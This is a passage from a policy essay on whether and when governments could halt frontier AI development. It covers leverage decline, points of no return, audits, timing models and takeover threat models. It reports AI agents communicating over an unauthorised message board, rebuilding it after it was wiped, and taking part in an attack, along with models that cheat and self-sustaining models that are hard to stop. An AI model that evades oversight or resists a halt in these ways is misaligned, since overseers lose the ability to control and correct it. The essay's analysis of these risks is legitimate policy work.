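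Several of these measures are easy to collect, and Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report the sensitive ones to governments in confidence. They recommend reading the measures together, since an increase in AI's role in major decisions would be more worrying if faults were also increasing. Toner and colleagues found that experts disagree about how AI research works, so even good data could fit both a coming explosion in AI progress and a coming plateau.

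Bodkin and colleagues raise the more practical problem that nobody has said what value of these measures would indicate too much risk. Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how much of their work AI does, but neither has proposed a level at which it would limit that work. Without one, officials may spend months debating each new figure.

### Triggers agreed in advance

Governments and companies could hold that debate early by agreeing, before the evidence arrives, on what evidence would lead to a halt. Fist and Khan think that concrete thresholds could also help people who disagree about the future to compromise. Someone who doubts that AI will ever do most AI research gives up little by agreeing to a limit that applies only if it does.

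Setting thresholds in advance can still leave a long delay, because someone has to gather and interpret the evidence. Anthropic had already set its thresholds for automated research, including an early-warning threshold and one for "dramatic acceleration". METR's view that the July models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold came only in November. The METR researcher Ajeya Cotra read METR's study and Anthropic's policy and thought that the threshold for dramatic acceleration "has already been crossed", as thezvi quotes her. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own view of where it stood "in the coming weeks". By then, gathering and interpreting the evidence had already taken almost a full doubling.

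A more precise threshold would leave less to interpret, but it might measure the wrong thing. One researcher interviewed by Field, Douglas and Krueger feared that the more concrete a red line became, the less it had to do with the danger people were worried about.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a trigger based on whether people understand the research they are responsible for. This avoids part of this difficulty because auditors can test people's understanding without predicting what a model will do. Independent auditors would select a piece of research and question the people responsible for it in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. Staff could use AI to find and display material, but not to answer the questions. If they couldn't explain how the work was designed and what it did, the company would have to stop developing it and hold back any system that depended on it until they could.

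The auditors could check a random sample of projects. If a share *f* of projects would fail, the chance that *k* audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ. If a quarter of projects would fail, 17 audits would have a 99% chance of finding one. If one in 20 would fail, the same chance would take 90 audits. Seventeen audits in three months seems manageable for a large company, but three months is three-quarters of a doubling at the current pace. No company has tried making these audits a condition for continuing research. Passing an audit also wouldn't show that the work is safe, since a team may understand exactly how it built a dangerous model.

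The proposal also contains a useful rule for disputes. A team that appealed a failed audit would stay under the restrictions until the appeal succeeded, and a team whose audit meeting was late would face the same restrictions until the meeting took place. The burden of delay would then fall on the developer instead of the public. The rule suits narrow halts better than broad ones, because applying it to a whole company would stop a lot of harmless research by mistake.

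### Letting AI help with the decision

AI could speed up some of the work of deciding. The automated monitors at OpenAI and Anthropic already detect problems much faster than people could.

AI has been much less useful for judging what the evidence means. METR asked models to design new evaluations for its November update, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments (Newsroom America). The agents that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack made similar errors of judgement. These results may soon be out of date, but the pattern has a plausible cause. Companies train models by rewarding success, which is easier when a computer can check the answer, so models can improve faster at coding than at deciding whether a model is dangerous.

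Chan and colleagues expect something similar in safety research, which may be harder to speed up than capability research because safety is harder to measure. If so, using AI for both kinds of research would not fully make up for the lost time. Evaluators would also have to trust their AI tools, which might share the faults of the model under test if they came from the same family.

### Authority to stop, and the parts that stay slow

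The most reliable way to save time may be to give someone advance authority to stop a project, as Amodei's proposed law would. A regulator who already had this power and took two weeks to act would lose about a tenth of a doubling. A government that had to pass a law first could lose several doublings. Writing the law would take just as long, but legislators could do it before an emergency, when less was at stake.

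Each of these reforms shortens a different part of the response lag. Automated monitoring helps people notice a problem, triggers reduce the argument over what to do, and standing authority removes the wait for permission. One reform can achieve little on its own. In the Medicare incident, the lag would have been 47 to 77 days, or 0.4 to 0.6 doublings, even with a 72-hour reporting rule.

Some steps in a decision take a minimum amount of time, even if AI helps analyse the results. To compare a model with people on a month-long task, evaluators have to wait a month for the people to finish or rely on an estimate. Side effects on jobs, security or mental health only appear once many people have used a system, and Chan and colleagues note that understanding a new technology's effects and responding to them already takes years.

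Deciding too quickly also has risks. Chan and colleagues worry that rapid progress could push governments into restrictions that are too broad or impossible to enforce. A regulator who stops a project in two weeks on weak evidence may lose the public support needed to stop the next one. Amodei counts time for public deliberation among the benefits of pacing. Unlike faster procedures, pacing lengthens the doubling time, so fewer doublings pass even if officials and voters take as long as before.

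International decisions are probably the hardest to speed up. The United States and China could agree on a trigger in advance, but both would have to accept the evidence that a company in either country had reached it. A government would have at least as much reason to keep such evidence from a foreign power as Anthropic had to keep METR's evidence from its rivals.

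## Gradual decline or sudden loss

If a government spends a year negotiating with a foreign power over what should trigger a halt, a halt will probably be harder to achieve by the end of that year. It may be only slightly harder, or it may be impossible because a company has published the weights of a dangerous model in the meantime. How much the government loses by waiting depends on which of these happens and on whether it can foresee the loss.

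### Four patterns

One way to compare leverage over time is to estimate a government's chance of carrying out a particular halt if it tried. The table shows four ways that chance might fall. The figures are illustrative, not forecasts.

| Pattern | Assumption | Now | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady erosion | The chance falls by a tenth of its value every year | 100% | 90% | 73% | 59% |
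| Four conditions | All four must hold, and each slips from 90% to 70% over five years | 66% | 55% | 37% | 24% |
| Self-reinforcing loss | The chance falls by 5% in the first year, and the rate doubles every year | 100% | 95% | 68% | 8% |
| Single event | Each year brings a 20% risk of an event that ends all leverage | 100% | 80% | 51% | 33% |

Steady erosion is the easiest pattern to plan for, because past years show roughly what another year of delay will cost.

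Any halt requires four conditions: seeing what is happening, deciding in time, enforcing the decision and bearing the losses. If each has a 90% chance of holding, and they fail independently, all four hold 66% of the time. At 70% each, the chance falls to 24%. An official who monitored only one condition would see it slip by 20 points while the government's overall chance of success fell by 42. Restoring one condition to 90% would raise the overall chance only from 24% to 31%. Assuming independence is too pessimistic if public alarm would strengthen several conditions at once. If all four always held or failed together, the overall chance at 70% each would be 70%.

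Self-reinforcing loss of leverage looks harmless at first. After two years, the chance that humans could halt AI development would still be 86%. Extending that trend would give 68% after five years, but the true figure would be 8%.

If leverage is lost in a single event with a 20% chance of happening each year, the average across possible histories falls smoothly, but in any one history leverage drops from full to none all at once. After three years, about half of the possible histories still have full leverage and the rest have none. A government that still had full leverage would have seen no decline, and would have learned little about the danger from that. If it had initially thought that the 20% yearly risk and no risk at all were equally likely, then after three years without a loss it should still put the chance that the risk was real at 34%.

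### Which mechanisms fit which pattern

Economic dependence on AI seems to reduce human leverage gradually, since companies sign contracts and customers reorganise their work over years. Better algorithms also reduce it month by month, though a discovery like the transformer can have the effect of about two years of ordinary algorithmic progress at once.

Delegation inside organisations is also gradual. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) argues that organisations give control away "one delegation at a time", for example when an AI agent keeps carrying out an instruction long after the person who gave it has changed jobs. It cites a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations had discovered agents that nobody there had authorised, and only about a fifth had a set way of shutting down old ones. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, and the paper treats its figures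 as rough.

The ability to do AI research has grown gradually, and nobody could name the day on which Claude became an AI researcher, even though each model's training ends on a particular day. Enforcement, however, would change abruptly once a model could do AI research, because inspectors would have to control inference as well as training. If the model then sped up the research that makes chips harder to police, the loss of human leverage could reinforce itself. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate suggests that companies had not reached that stage.

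Publishing a model's weights is the clearest example of a sudden loss of leverage, because thousands of people can copy the file before anyone objects. The review *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Meta had a detailed four-step process for pausing development but no plan for withdrawing a model already in use. The likely reason, according to the review, was that Meta released open models, which a company can't recall.

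A gradual decline can also end in a sudden loss. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a sudden catastrophe with one in which many smaller harms weaken society until a modest shock brings it down. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes the second kind as a gradual loss of control with no single defining event, yet its description also ends with a critical event that triggers the catastrophe. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated traders reacted to one another and the American stock market lost about a trillion dollars within minutes. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), failures of this kind have a clear trigger, but the weakness behind them builds up beforehand.

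These works are about catastrophes, but a loss of leverage could take the same course. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years and had used many of its powers, though never the strongest one, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Similarly, a government could spend several years gradually losing its ability to halt AI development and discover this only when it tried. OpenAI made a similar discovery on a smaller scale in September, when it learned during a real alert that its automatic stop did not work.

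### Barnett's fifteen pathways

Barnett's list of the ways in which governments could lose the option to restrain AI is the most systematic attempt to sort these mechanisms. He divides fifteen pathways into four groups and rates how hard it would be to reverse each one:

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | | Governments lose track of existing chips; they lose track of new production | Owners defeat the monitoring of their chips |
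| Limits on training | Algorithms keep improving; new kinds of AI need far less compute, or models gain ability by running for longer | Developers train models across many small clusters; restrictions on research fail | |
| Dangerous models | A company develops one; someone releases one; someone releases one that can survive on its own | | |
| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI or to support its development; power spreads among more countries, or the United States and China go to war | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody credibly threatens to punish violations |

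He also marks where one pathway can cause another or make its effects worse. His table contains 47 such links, 16 of which are direct causes. Eight of the 16 lead to the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, which he considers almost impossible to undo. Two of those eight pathways are reversible in themselves. Governments could repair monitoring that an owner had defeated, or persuade a state to readmit inspectors, but this would fully restore their position only if they did it before somebody trained the dangerous model.

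Some of the links form loops. If restrictions on research fail, algorithms improve, which makes it easier to train a dangerous model. If that model can do research, the failed restrictions matter even more. Dependence on AI and the influence of AI companies also strengthen each other. Such loops could produce the self-reinforcing pattern, though Barnett doesn't estimate how strong any link is.

The ratings are one author's judgements in a workshop paper, and he works for an organisation that wants a halt. At least three of the ratings look open to dispute.

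Barnett's rating of algorithmic progress is right about methods that researchers have already published, since these cannot be withdrawn. But the pathway being rated is continued progress, which a government could slow at any time by limiting the number of researchers and the chips available for experiments. If a halt came before a company's unpublished methods leaked, a secret project elsewhere would also have to rediscover them.

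Barnett also rates developing a dangerous model as no easier to reverse than releasing it, because a company could never prove to a rival country that it had deleted every copy. Yet development seems much easier to reverse than release if every copy is on one company's isolated machines. The lack of proof would be a serious problem for an international agreement, but a government that trusted the company might consider deletion good enough for a halt at home. A model that is dangerous because it finds software flaws also becomes less dangerous as engineers fix them, while the danger from a model that can do AI research does not fade in this way. Barnett's highest rating is easier to defend for models that can survive on their own. He cites a RAND report that considers stopping them by shutting down the global internet or setting off electromagnetic pulses high in the atmosphere, and notes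 that even these measures might fail.

Company influence may be harder to reverse than Barnett suggests. Voters can elect different politicians, and the industry's money bought less than it hoped for in the 2026 midterms, which supports his rating for now. But the rating depends on voters and officials still being able to weigh arguments about AI on their merits. If companies learned to shape public opinion with their own models, as Barnett fears, voters and officials would be less able to reverse that influence.

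### Points of no return

A flight's point of no return is the place after which the aircraft doesn't have enough fuel to go back to where it took off. Pilots can calculate it in advance from their fuel and the distance flown. Passing it is normal, and most flights that do so land safely.

The point of no return for halting AI development is the moment after which a particular actor can no longer bring about a particular kind of halt without consequences it would find unacceptable. A government that lacks the votes for a law imposing a halt has not passed this point if it might win them at the next election. An actor can also reach this point at different times for different kinds of halt. The US government, for example, might lose the ability to stop all training worldwide years before it loses the ability to stop one American company.

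The point of no return usually comes before the event that makes it obvious. Suppose a company is going to publish the weights of a dangerous model on 1 December, and the government needs 120 days to stop the release. The point of no return is 3 August. On 4 August the weights are still secret and nothing appears to have changed, but the government can no longer act in time. If it already had legal authority and could act within 14 days, the point of no return would be 17 November.

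*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2002 that a slow decline of humanity might take a long time to play out, while near-term choices determined whether it happened. In *The date of AI Takeover* (2020), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo applied this idea to AI. He argued that the date that matters is "the day we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". By this definition, the date could come years before any AI system holds political power.

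He gave three examples. In one, a company has contained a superhuman system that nobody knows how to make safe, and there is no time to persuade its rivals not to build their own. In another, weaker systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that opposition to slowing down is too strong to overcome. In the last, AI tools for persuasion have damaged public debate so badly that no government or company will take the risks seriously.

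Kokotajlo's definition of the point of no return is broader than the loss of leverage to halt AI development, because it covers every way of reducing the risk, including research into making AI safe. If that research succeeded, people could lose the ability to halt development without reaching his point of no return. He also allowed that the loss he described might happen gradually over several years, and might already have begun.

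Kokotajlo's December 2020 follow-up, *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, refers to the day "we lose most of our ability to reduce AI risk" and adds that this "day" will probably be an extended period. Its main argument is that economic statistics may give no warning. An AI system might cost too much to replace many workers but still be worth the price to a political faction that wanted its advice. Kokotajlo compares this with European colonialism, noting that by 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth had barely changed. He warns against relying heavily on such comparisons.

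### Can anyone see the point in advance?

Barnett argues that governments can't calculate a point of no return the way a pilot can. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and a model's abilities are unknown until it is trained. There is also no reliable way to measure whether a model could set off dangerous AI development on its own. He concludes that governments should act early.

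This argument is convincing for capability thresholds but much less so for events that someone has to decide on. A company knows when it will start a large training run and chooses whether to publish a model's weights, even though nobody can be sure how dangerous the model will be. A government could treat every such decision as a possible point of no return without knowing which one would turn out to be real.

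Knowing that the point is uncertain also doesn't help a government decide how early to act. An invisible point could be ten years away or already behind us, and Barnett's advice is the same in both cases. *Radical Optionality* similarly objects that precautionary regulation starts from uncertainty about the risks and so offers little guidance about what to regulate. It recommends that governments prepare to respond to many different scenarios. Barnett's recommendations, such as tracking chips and developing ways to monitor them, are specific and fit this approach quite well. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much to give up now, and nobody can settle that without at least a rough estimate of the yearly risk.

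### Does a continuous decline have such a point?

Someone might argue that if AI improves smoothly, human leverage declines smoothly too, so there would be no single day on which people lost control.

Smooth changes can still be fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which has no sudden steps but nobody would want to ski down. It discusses a model by Tom Davidson, who predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

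A smooth decline in leverage also falls below any fixed requirement at a definite time. Suppose the longest halt a coalition could maintain is 60 months today and shrinks by 10% a year. If researchers need 36 months to make AI safe, the coalition can no longer give them enough time after about 4.8 years. If they need only 24 months, this happens after about 8.7 years. Since nobody knows how long researchers need, the date can only be estimated as a range, much like Kokotajlo's extended period.

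The objection is still right that missing one of these dates does not end all leverage. A coalition that can no longer maintain a 36-month halt may manage 30 months, which might be enough to solve part of the problem. A government that can no longer prevent a model's development may be able to prevent its release. But the objection doesn't apply to the release of a model's weights, because they are either public or not.

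### Leverage can recover

Most accounts of gradual decline assume it continues in one direction. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kasirzadeh and *Gradual Disempowerment* for including only the feedback that makes matters worse. People notice what a technology is doing to them, and some organise against it. In 1811 and 1812 English textile workers broke the power looms that threatened their jobs, and in the 1830s farm workers destroyed threshing machines. Neither revolt had much lasting effect, but Jedlička thinks workers displaced by AI may be better organised because many are highly skilled professionals.

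He expects the path of AI to branch, reverse or change abruptly. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society caused by people expecting extremely powerful AI, possibly before that AI exists. Railways are one of his examples of how early choices constrain later ones, but they also show that an entrenched system can change. American railways used more than twenty incompatible track widths before the Civil War, and the Union's victory hastened the move to a single standard.

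Each of Barnett's links makes a loss more likely or more serious, which is the same weakness Jedlička criticises in other accounts, though Barnett recognises elsewhere that job losses and misuse could reduce public support for AI. The events of 2026 fit Jedlička's argument better, because calls for restraint grew after the Hugging Face attack.

A political movement can recover only some kinds of leverage, however. It could reduce companies' influence, persuade states to accept inspections or make voters willing to bear greater losses, but it could not take back model weights that have already been published. Jedlička also expects companies, their workers and others who depend on AI to form a bloc to defend it, so resistance to a halt might grow along with the movement for one.

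### Signs of a loss

Governments could watch for a decline in leverage by estimating how many advanced chips manufacturers had sold and subtracting the number in known data centres. The number of missing chips matters more than the share. If manufacturers had sold 10 million chips and governments could locate 95% of them, 500,000 would be missing. If sales then reached 20 million and governments could locate 97%, the share located would be higher, but 600,000 chips would be missing. Barnett recommends that new chips carry tamper-resistant devices that report their location and can't be switched off, which would make the count more reliable.

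To interpret the count, governments need an estimate of how many chips a dangerous model requires. Researchers could measure each year how much compute it takes to train a model to a fixed level of ability. Comparing this with the count would show what share of the necessary compute a secret project might have, which would help governments estimate how long a halt would hold. Governments would also need to follow progress in distributed training, which lets developers train one model across many separate clusters. Today, 600,000 missing chips in 10,000 places would be much less worrying than the same number in one building. Better distributed training would narrow that difference, and AI companies and smaller groups continue to publish research on it. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for the data traffic it creates, although a skilled developer might disguise it.

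A third sign is how long a halt takes. Companies could run unannounced drills and publish how many minutes passed before every agent and training run had stopped. If the time grew from year to year, the company would be losing control of its own systems, even if its managers still had full authority. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop is only a claim until someone has used or tested it, and that outsiders should observe the test. They also want companies to report how many decisions changed after someone objected, because a company that listens to objections may rarely need an emergency stop.

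A drill should check whether the halt lasts. During the incidents that led to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI wiped a message board that its agents had been using to communicate without permission. The agents built a new one within days of the evaluations restarting. An expert panel established by the UN General Assembly concluded that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could control more capable systems. A successful drill is also weak evidence that a halt would work if the company opposed it, because its staff carry out the drill willingly.

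Companies could also publish how long they took to build each model and how long independent reviewers took to check it. Rosenbacke and colleagues are most concerned about "review debt", which grows when a company starts on a new model before anyone has resolved the serious questions about the last one. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May, but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July. A growing gap between the first sign of a problem and an adequate assessment of it would be a warning, though Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that no particular ratio of building time to checking time marks a loss of control.

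These measures would all be better at detecting gradual erosion than at predicting a single event. The number of missing chips could stay constant and every drill could succeed until the day a company published the weights of a dangerous model. To prevent that, a government would need to know about the decision beforehand. A law could require companies to give 30 days' notice before releasing a frontier model's weights. That would be enough time for a regulator that could act within 14 days, but not for a government that needed 120.

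## Halting now or waiting until AI is more capable

A government that could halt AI development in time might still choose to wait. Many people who take the dangers seriously would rather wait, because they expect a halt to achieve more once AI is more capable. Since 2023 they have usually proposed a conditional pause, which, like the checkpoint Rodriguez describes, would stop developers only after a model had reached a set level of danger in tests. Others want to halt as soon as possible, whatever today's models can do.

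A conditional pause is easier to agree on than an immediate halt, because almost everyone accepts that nobody should build a very dangerous system, and signatories give up nothing on the day they sign. An immediate halt is simpler to explain and harder to evade, because it doesn't depend on test results that a company might influence. But most of the disagreement is about what people would gain by waiting and whether they could still halt afterwards.

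### Safety research on stronger models

The main reason to wait is that researchers can learn more from a powerful model than from a weak one. Amodei changed his mind about slowing down for this reason. He asks what anyone would have done with extra time in 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent. He writes that studying their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can cheat and attack computer networks, so researchers can watch these faults appear and try to correct them. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could now greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would use the time for alignment, testing, more careful operations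 and research into what happens inside models.

Amodei is probably right that a pause in 2023 would have produced little safety research, though governments could have used it to start tracking chips. It is harder to say when his reasoning stops favouring a later pause. Each year's models will be better to study than the previous year's, so someone who considered only the quality of the research would never halt.

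Stronger models could also do some of the safety research themselves. Supporters of an early halt reply that such models would speed up capability research too, probably by more, because its results are easier to measure. They also doubt that AI will be as useful in fields like philosophy and long-term strategy, where there is no quick way to check an answer. A model that was bad at these but very persuasive might talk people into worse ideas. People who prefer to wait answer that philosophy needs only thinking, while most sciences also need slow experiments, so a competent AI could speed up philosophy more than biology. This year models still did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If developers used an early halt to correct this weakness, the next generation of models would be more useful during a later halt.

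Waiting for AI's help also makes a halt harder to enforce. A ban on using research-capable models would stop the safety work that justified waiting, and exempting that work would leave the models running. Carlsmith accepts this difficulty. He thinks the main purpose of a halt should be alignment research on real AI systems, including research done by AI, and doubts that governments could forbid everything dangerous for several decades.

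### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes the most detailed case for a short halt late in development. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will die without it. His model counts only the interests of people alive today and assumes that, without superintelligence, they have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, the model assumes that medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, raising life expectancy to about 1,400 years.

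If the only choice were between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, launching would raise life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 was greater than 40. Here *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, 1,400 is life expectancy in years if it doesn't, and 40 is life expectancy without it. The condition holds for any risk below about 97%, but this threshold depends heavily on how much superintelligence is assumed to improve medicine. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, launching would raise life expectancy only if the risk were below a third.

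The more realistic choice is how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let *p* be the risk today and suppose that it falls by a fixed percentage each year, which corresponds to a continuous rate *r*. People die at a yearly rate of *m*₀ = 1/40 before the launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The best wait, in years, is then:

*w* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

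If the value in square brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero. The formula gives these results:

| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 99% | 35.5 years | 15.9 years | 4.9 years | 2.0 years |

Long waits make sense mostly when the risk is high and safety research reduces it at a moderate pace. If the research is very fast, a short wait achieves most of the benefit, and if it is very slow, waiting helps so little that taking the risk is usually better.

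A later version of the model separates the time before artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work) from a pause between building AGI and using it widely. Bostrom expects safety research to be most productive just after AGI is built, because researchers can then study the actual system and get its help. He assumes this research moves very fast for some weeks or months, fast for about another year, and then more slowly. Under most of his assumptions, the best pause starts just after AGI is built and lasts months or a few years. In many scenarios he also finds it best to speed up the work leading to AGI.

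The best launch date also differs between people. Bostrom finds that giving extra weight to the interests of old, sick and poor people shortens the best delay, because they have less to lose from a risky launch and less time to wait. Counting future generations, which he leaves for later work, would probably lengthen it.

The model assumes that the ability to halt AI development does not decline over time. The decision-maker can choose a pause of any length after AGI. Waiting leads to deaths and delays benefits, but it never makes a pause harder to achieve. The model leaves out the possibility that a rival takes the lead, someone steals the weights, or a government finds that it lacks the power to act. This matters most for the advice to hurry at first, because hurrying would leave governments less time to prepare the monitoring that a later pause might need.

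Bostrom acknowledges that nobody has full control over the timing and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. The pause he finds most attractive requires little leverage over others, because a leading developer would use its lead to take extra precautions and resume when a competitor caught up. He estimates current leads at a few months, which might be long enough for a company to pause alone during the most productive weeks of safety research. But a pause of a year or more would require competitors to stop too, under the kind of agreement that could become harder to enforce.

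### Can people halt AI more than once?

Some people who prefer to wait think society will accept only one short halt and should save it for the most dangerous moment. Whether they are right depends on who halts. If a developer that is three months ahead pauses alone for three months, it uses up its lead and can't pause again later without falling behind. If every serious developer stopped together, none would lose its lead, and the only thing that could run out is the willingness to stop.

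Supporters of an early halt think that willingness to halt AI development would grow with practice. After a first halt, a government would have trained inspectors, tested legal powers and perhaps a working agreement with other countries. People would also know that a halt was possible, which many now doubt. Critics point to the COVID-19 pandemic, which taught scientists how to produce vaccines much faster but left many people hostile to restrictions, so restrictions may be harder to impose in the next pandemic. A halt to AI research would disrupt daily life far less than a lockdown did if people could keep using existing products, but it would alarm investors, and their losses would be easy to see.

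OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some of their work more than once this year. These halts were short and voluntary, so they are weak evidence of whether voters would accept a second national halt after an unpopular first one.

The new measures are too mild to use up much political will, but the delays they cause are also short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates these delays with a model by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group he works for. If Anthropic kept to its 14-day wait before using each new model for capability research, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. If everyone waited the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends, it would come about two months later, and AI that can do nearly all office work would come about three and a half to five months later. Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks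 would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland suspects this estimate is slightly too low. All these figures are medians with wide uncertainty. Lifland still values the 14-day wait as practice.

Häggström considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI was improving itself. A 14-day wait before each would add up to 84 days.

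An early halt might also look like a false alarm. Bostrom warns that people could conclude the pause was pointless and refuse to support another one when it would be useful. He also worries that if nobody heeds a call for a pause and no catastrophe follows, the people who called for it will lose credibility. This second problem affects anyone who warns about AI, including people who would prefer to halt later.

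Even a later halt could provoke a backlash, because a successful halt prevents the harm that would have proved it necessary. Supporters of an early halt instead think that many people dislike AI but feel powerless to change its course, and that seeing a government stop it would encourage them to demand more. Polls show widespread concern about AI, but nobody has measured how people would react to an actual halt.

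A pause that turned out to be a false alarm would do less damage if it had a clear purpose and a stated end. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time and show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If China refused and seemed determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead. People could judge such a pause by whether it led to negotiations, even if no dangerous model appeared. Its length would still depend on the American lead, which ChinaTalk puts at six to seven months. If the talks failed, opponents would say the country had wasted part of that lead.

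### Are today's models dangerous enough?

Another reason to wait is that current models may not be able to cause a catastrophe. Even the attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did little economic damage, as Amodei acknowledges. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) disputes that AI systems that improve their own software will become all-powerful and independent of people. If that is right, little would be lost by waiting for stronger evidence.

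People who want to halt now reply that by the time anyone is confident of the danger, it will be too late. Testers mostly look for dangers they can already describe, such as help with biological weapons, and may miss others. This argument is too broad on its own, since it would count against any AI system more capable than the last. It is more convincing given that a halt takes time to arrange. The United States would have to decide to halt, agree terms with China and persuade other countries to join. The United States and the Soviet Union took about two and a half years, from 1969 to 1972, to reach their first agreements limiting strategic nuclear weapons, and nine years to conclude START I. If governments opened talks on AI only once the danger was obvious, they might still be negotiating when it arrived.

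Governments can act much faster at home. US export controls took two of Anthropic's models out of service for several weeks this year, though they restricted who could use the models and did not stop Anthropic from developing new ones. An alarmed administration might order the largest American companies to stop training and settle the details afterwards. It could then negotiate with China while the order was in force, using the threat to resume training. No government has yet tried to halt AI development, so nobody knows how quickly one could do so or how well companies would comply.

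The essay *We're Not Ready* says, "If it were all up to me, the world would pause now," but is less certain that a partial pause, the kind governments are likely to attempt, would be good. It puts the risk of AI transforming the world within a few years above 10%, and doubts that protective measures could be ready by then. Better information security could take years, and even decades might not be enough for alignment research. Someone with this view may care more about how much of AI development a halt covers than about when it starts.

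### Value against feasibility

Much of this dispute comes down to whether a later halt would be so much more useful that it would make up for being less likely. In an online debate, one supporter of waiting guessed that a halt might be ten times as beneficial once AI could help with the problems. If a month of halt is worth *v* times as much later, waiting is the better choice when:

*v* × (chance of a halt later) > (chance of a halt now)

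If a later month is worth ten times as much as a month now (*v* = 10), waiting is better only while the chance of still being able to halt stays above a tenth of today's. If that chance is 30% now, it must stay above 3%. If a later month is worth only twice as much, the chance must stay above 15%.

The four illustrative patterns of declining leverage described earlier give an idea of how demanding this is. The table shows how much more valuable a later month would have to be to justify waiting:

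| Pattern | Share of today's chance left after 3 years | Value needed | Share left after 5 years | Value needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady erosion | 73% | 1.4 times | 59% | 1.7 times |
| Four conditions | 56% | 1.8 times | 37% | 2.7 times |
| Self-reinforcing loss | 68% | 1.5 times | 8% | 12 times |
| Single event | 51% | 2.0 times | 33% | 3.1 times |

Someone who accepts the tenfold figure should be willing to wait three years under any of these patterns, and five years unless the loss reinforces itself. Someone who thinks a later month would be worth only twice as much should wait five years only under steady erosion. The decision therefore depends heavily on the tenfold figure, which is a tentative guess.

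It probably doesn't apply to every month of a long halt, because on Bostrom's assumptions safety research would advance fastest at the beginning. Suppose each of the first two months of a late halt were worth ten of today's months, and each later month were worth two. A full year would then be worth 40 of today's months, or 3.3 per month of halt.

The comparison also depends on how long the halt would last, because a later halt might be shorter. Suppose a government has a 30% chance of achieving a 24-month halt today, which is worth 7.2 months on average. If it waits, it can achieve a halt of only three months, equivalent to a 22-month halt today under the assumption above. Waiting is clearly better if the chance of success rises to 60%, since the later halt is then worth 13.2 of today's months on average. If the chance stays at 30%, the average is 6.6 months, and halting now is slightly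 better.

The comparison also assumes that a government must choose one date, but it could halt twice. Suppose that the chance of a one-month halt is 30% now and 20% later, and that a later month is worth ten early ones. Waiting is then worth an expected 0.2 × 10 = 2 early months. Trying both times is worth 2.3 if the first attempt has no effect on the second, 2.8 if it raises the later chance to 25%, and 1.8 if it lowers the later chance to 15%. The early halt itself adds only 0.3, as much as raising the later chance by three percentage points. If the tenfold figure is right, the value of an early halt therefore depends mainly on whether it would make a later one easier. People disagree about this, and one participant in these debates puts the odds that it would at about even.

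A catastrophe could also happen before the later date. If there is a 10% chance of this, the later halt is worth a tenth less, and the chance of achieving it needed to justify waiting rises only from a tenth of today's chance to about a ninth. This understates the problem because the comparison counts only months of research, not the harm from the catastrophe. Carlsmith notes that the risk of a biological catastrophe may rise as AI gives more people the relevant skills, which is a reason to halt earlier. Bostrom points out that a halt could also prolong dangers from existing AI that more advanced systems might have reduced.

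The chance of a halt depends on will as well as leverage. Suppose a government has a 5% chance of trying to halt AI development today and an 80% chance of succeeding if it tries. The overall chance of a halt is 4%. If the government became much more alarmed over three years, its chance of trying might rise to 40% while its chance of success fell to 40%. The overall chance would then be 16%, four times as high, even though leverage had halved. This supports waiting only if an early attempt is unlikely anyway. Protecting leverage in the meantime could double the overall chance to 32% by keeping the success rate at 80%.

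### Keeping the option open

Governments could prepare for a halt without starting one. In its June statement, quoted by the Internet Governance Project, Anthropic wanted the world to be able to slow or briefly stop work on the strongest models so that society and safety research could catch up. Fist and Khan propose preparations they call low-regret because they would do little harm if the risks turned out to be small. They give the US government seven goals, which they plan to turn into 23 specific policies. Barnett's recommendations overlap with theirs, but he wants governments to be able to impose a much broader halt.

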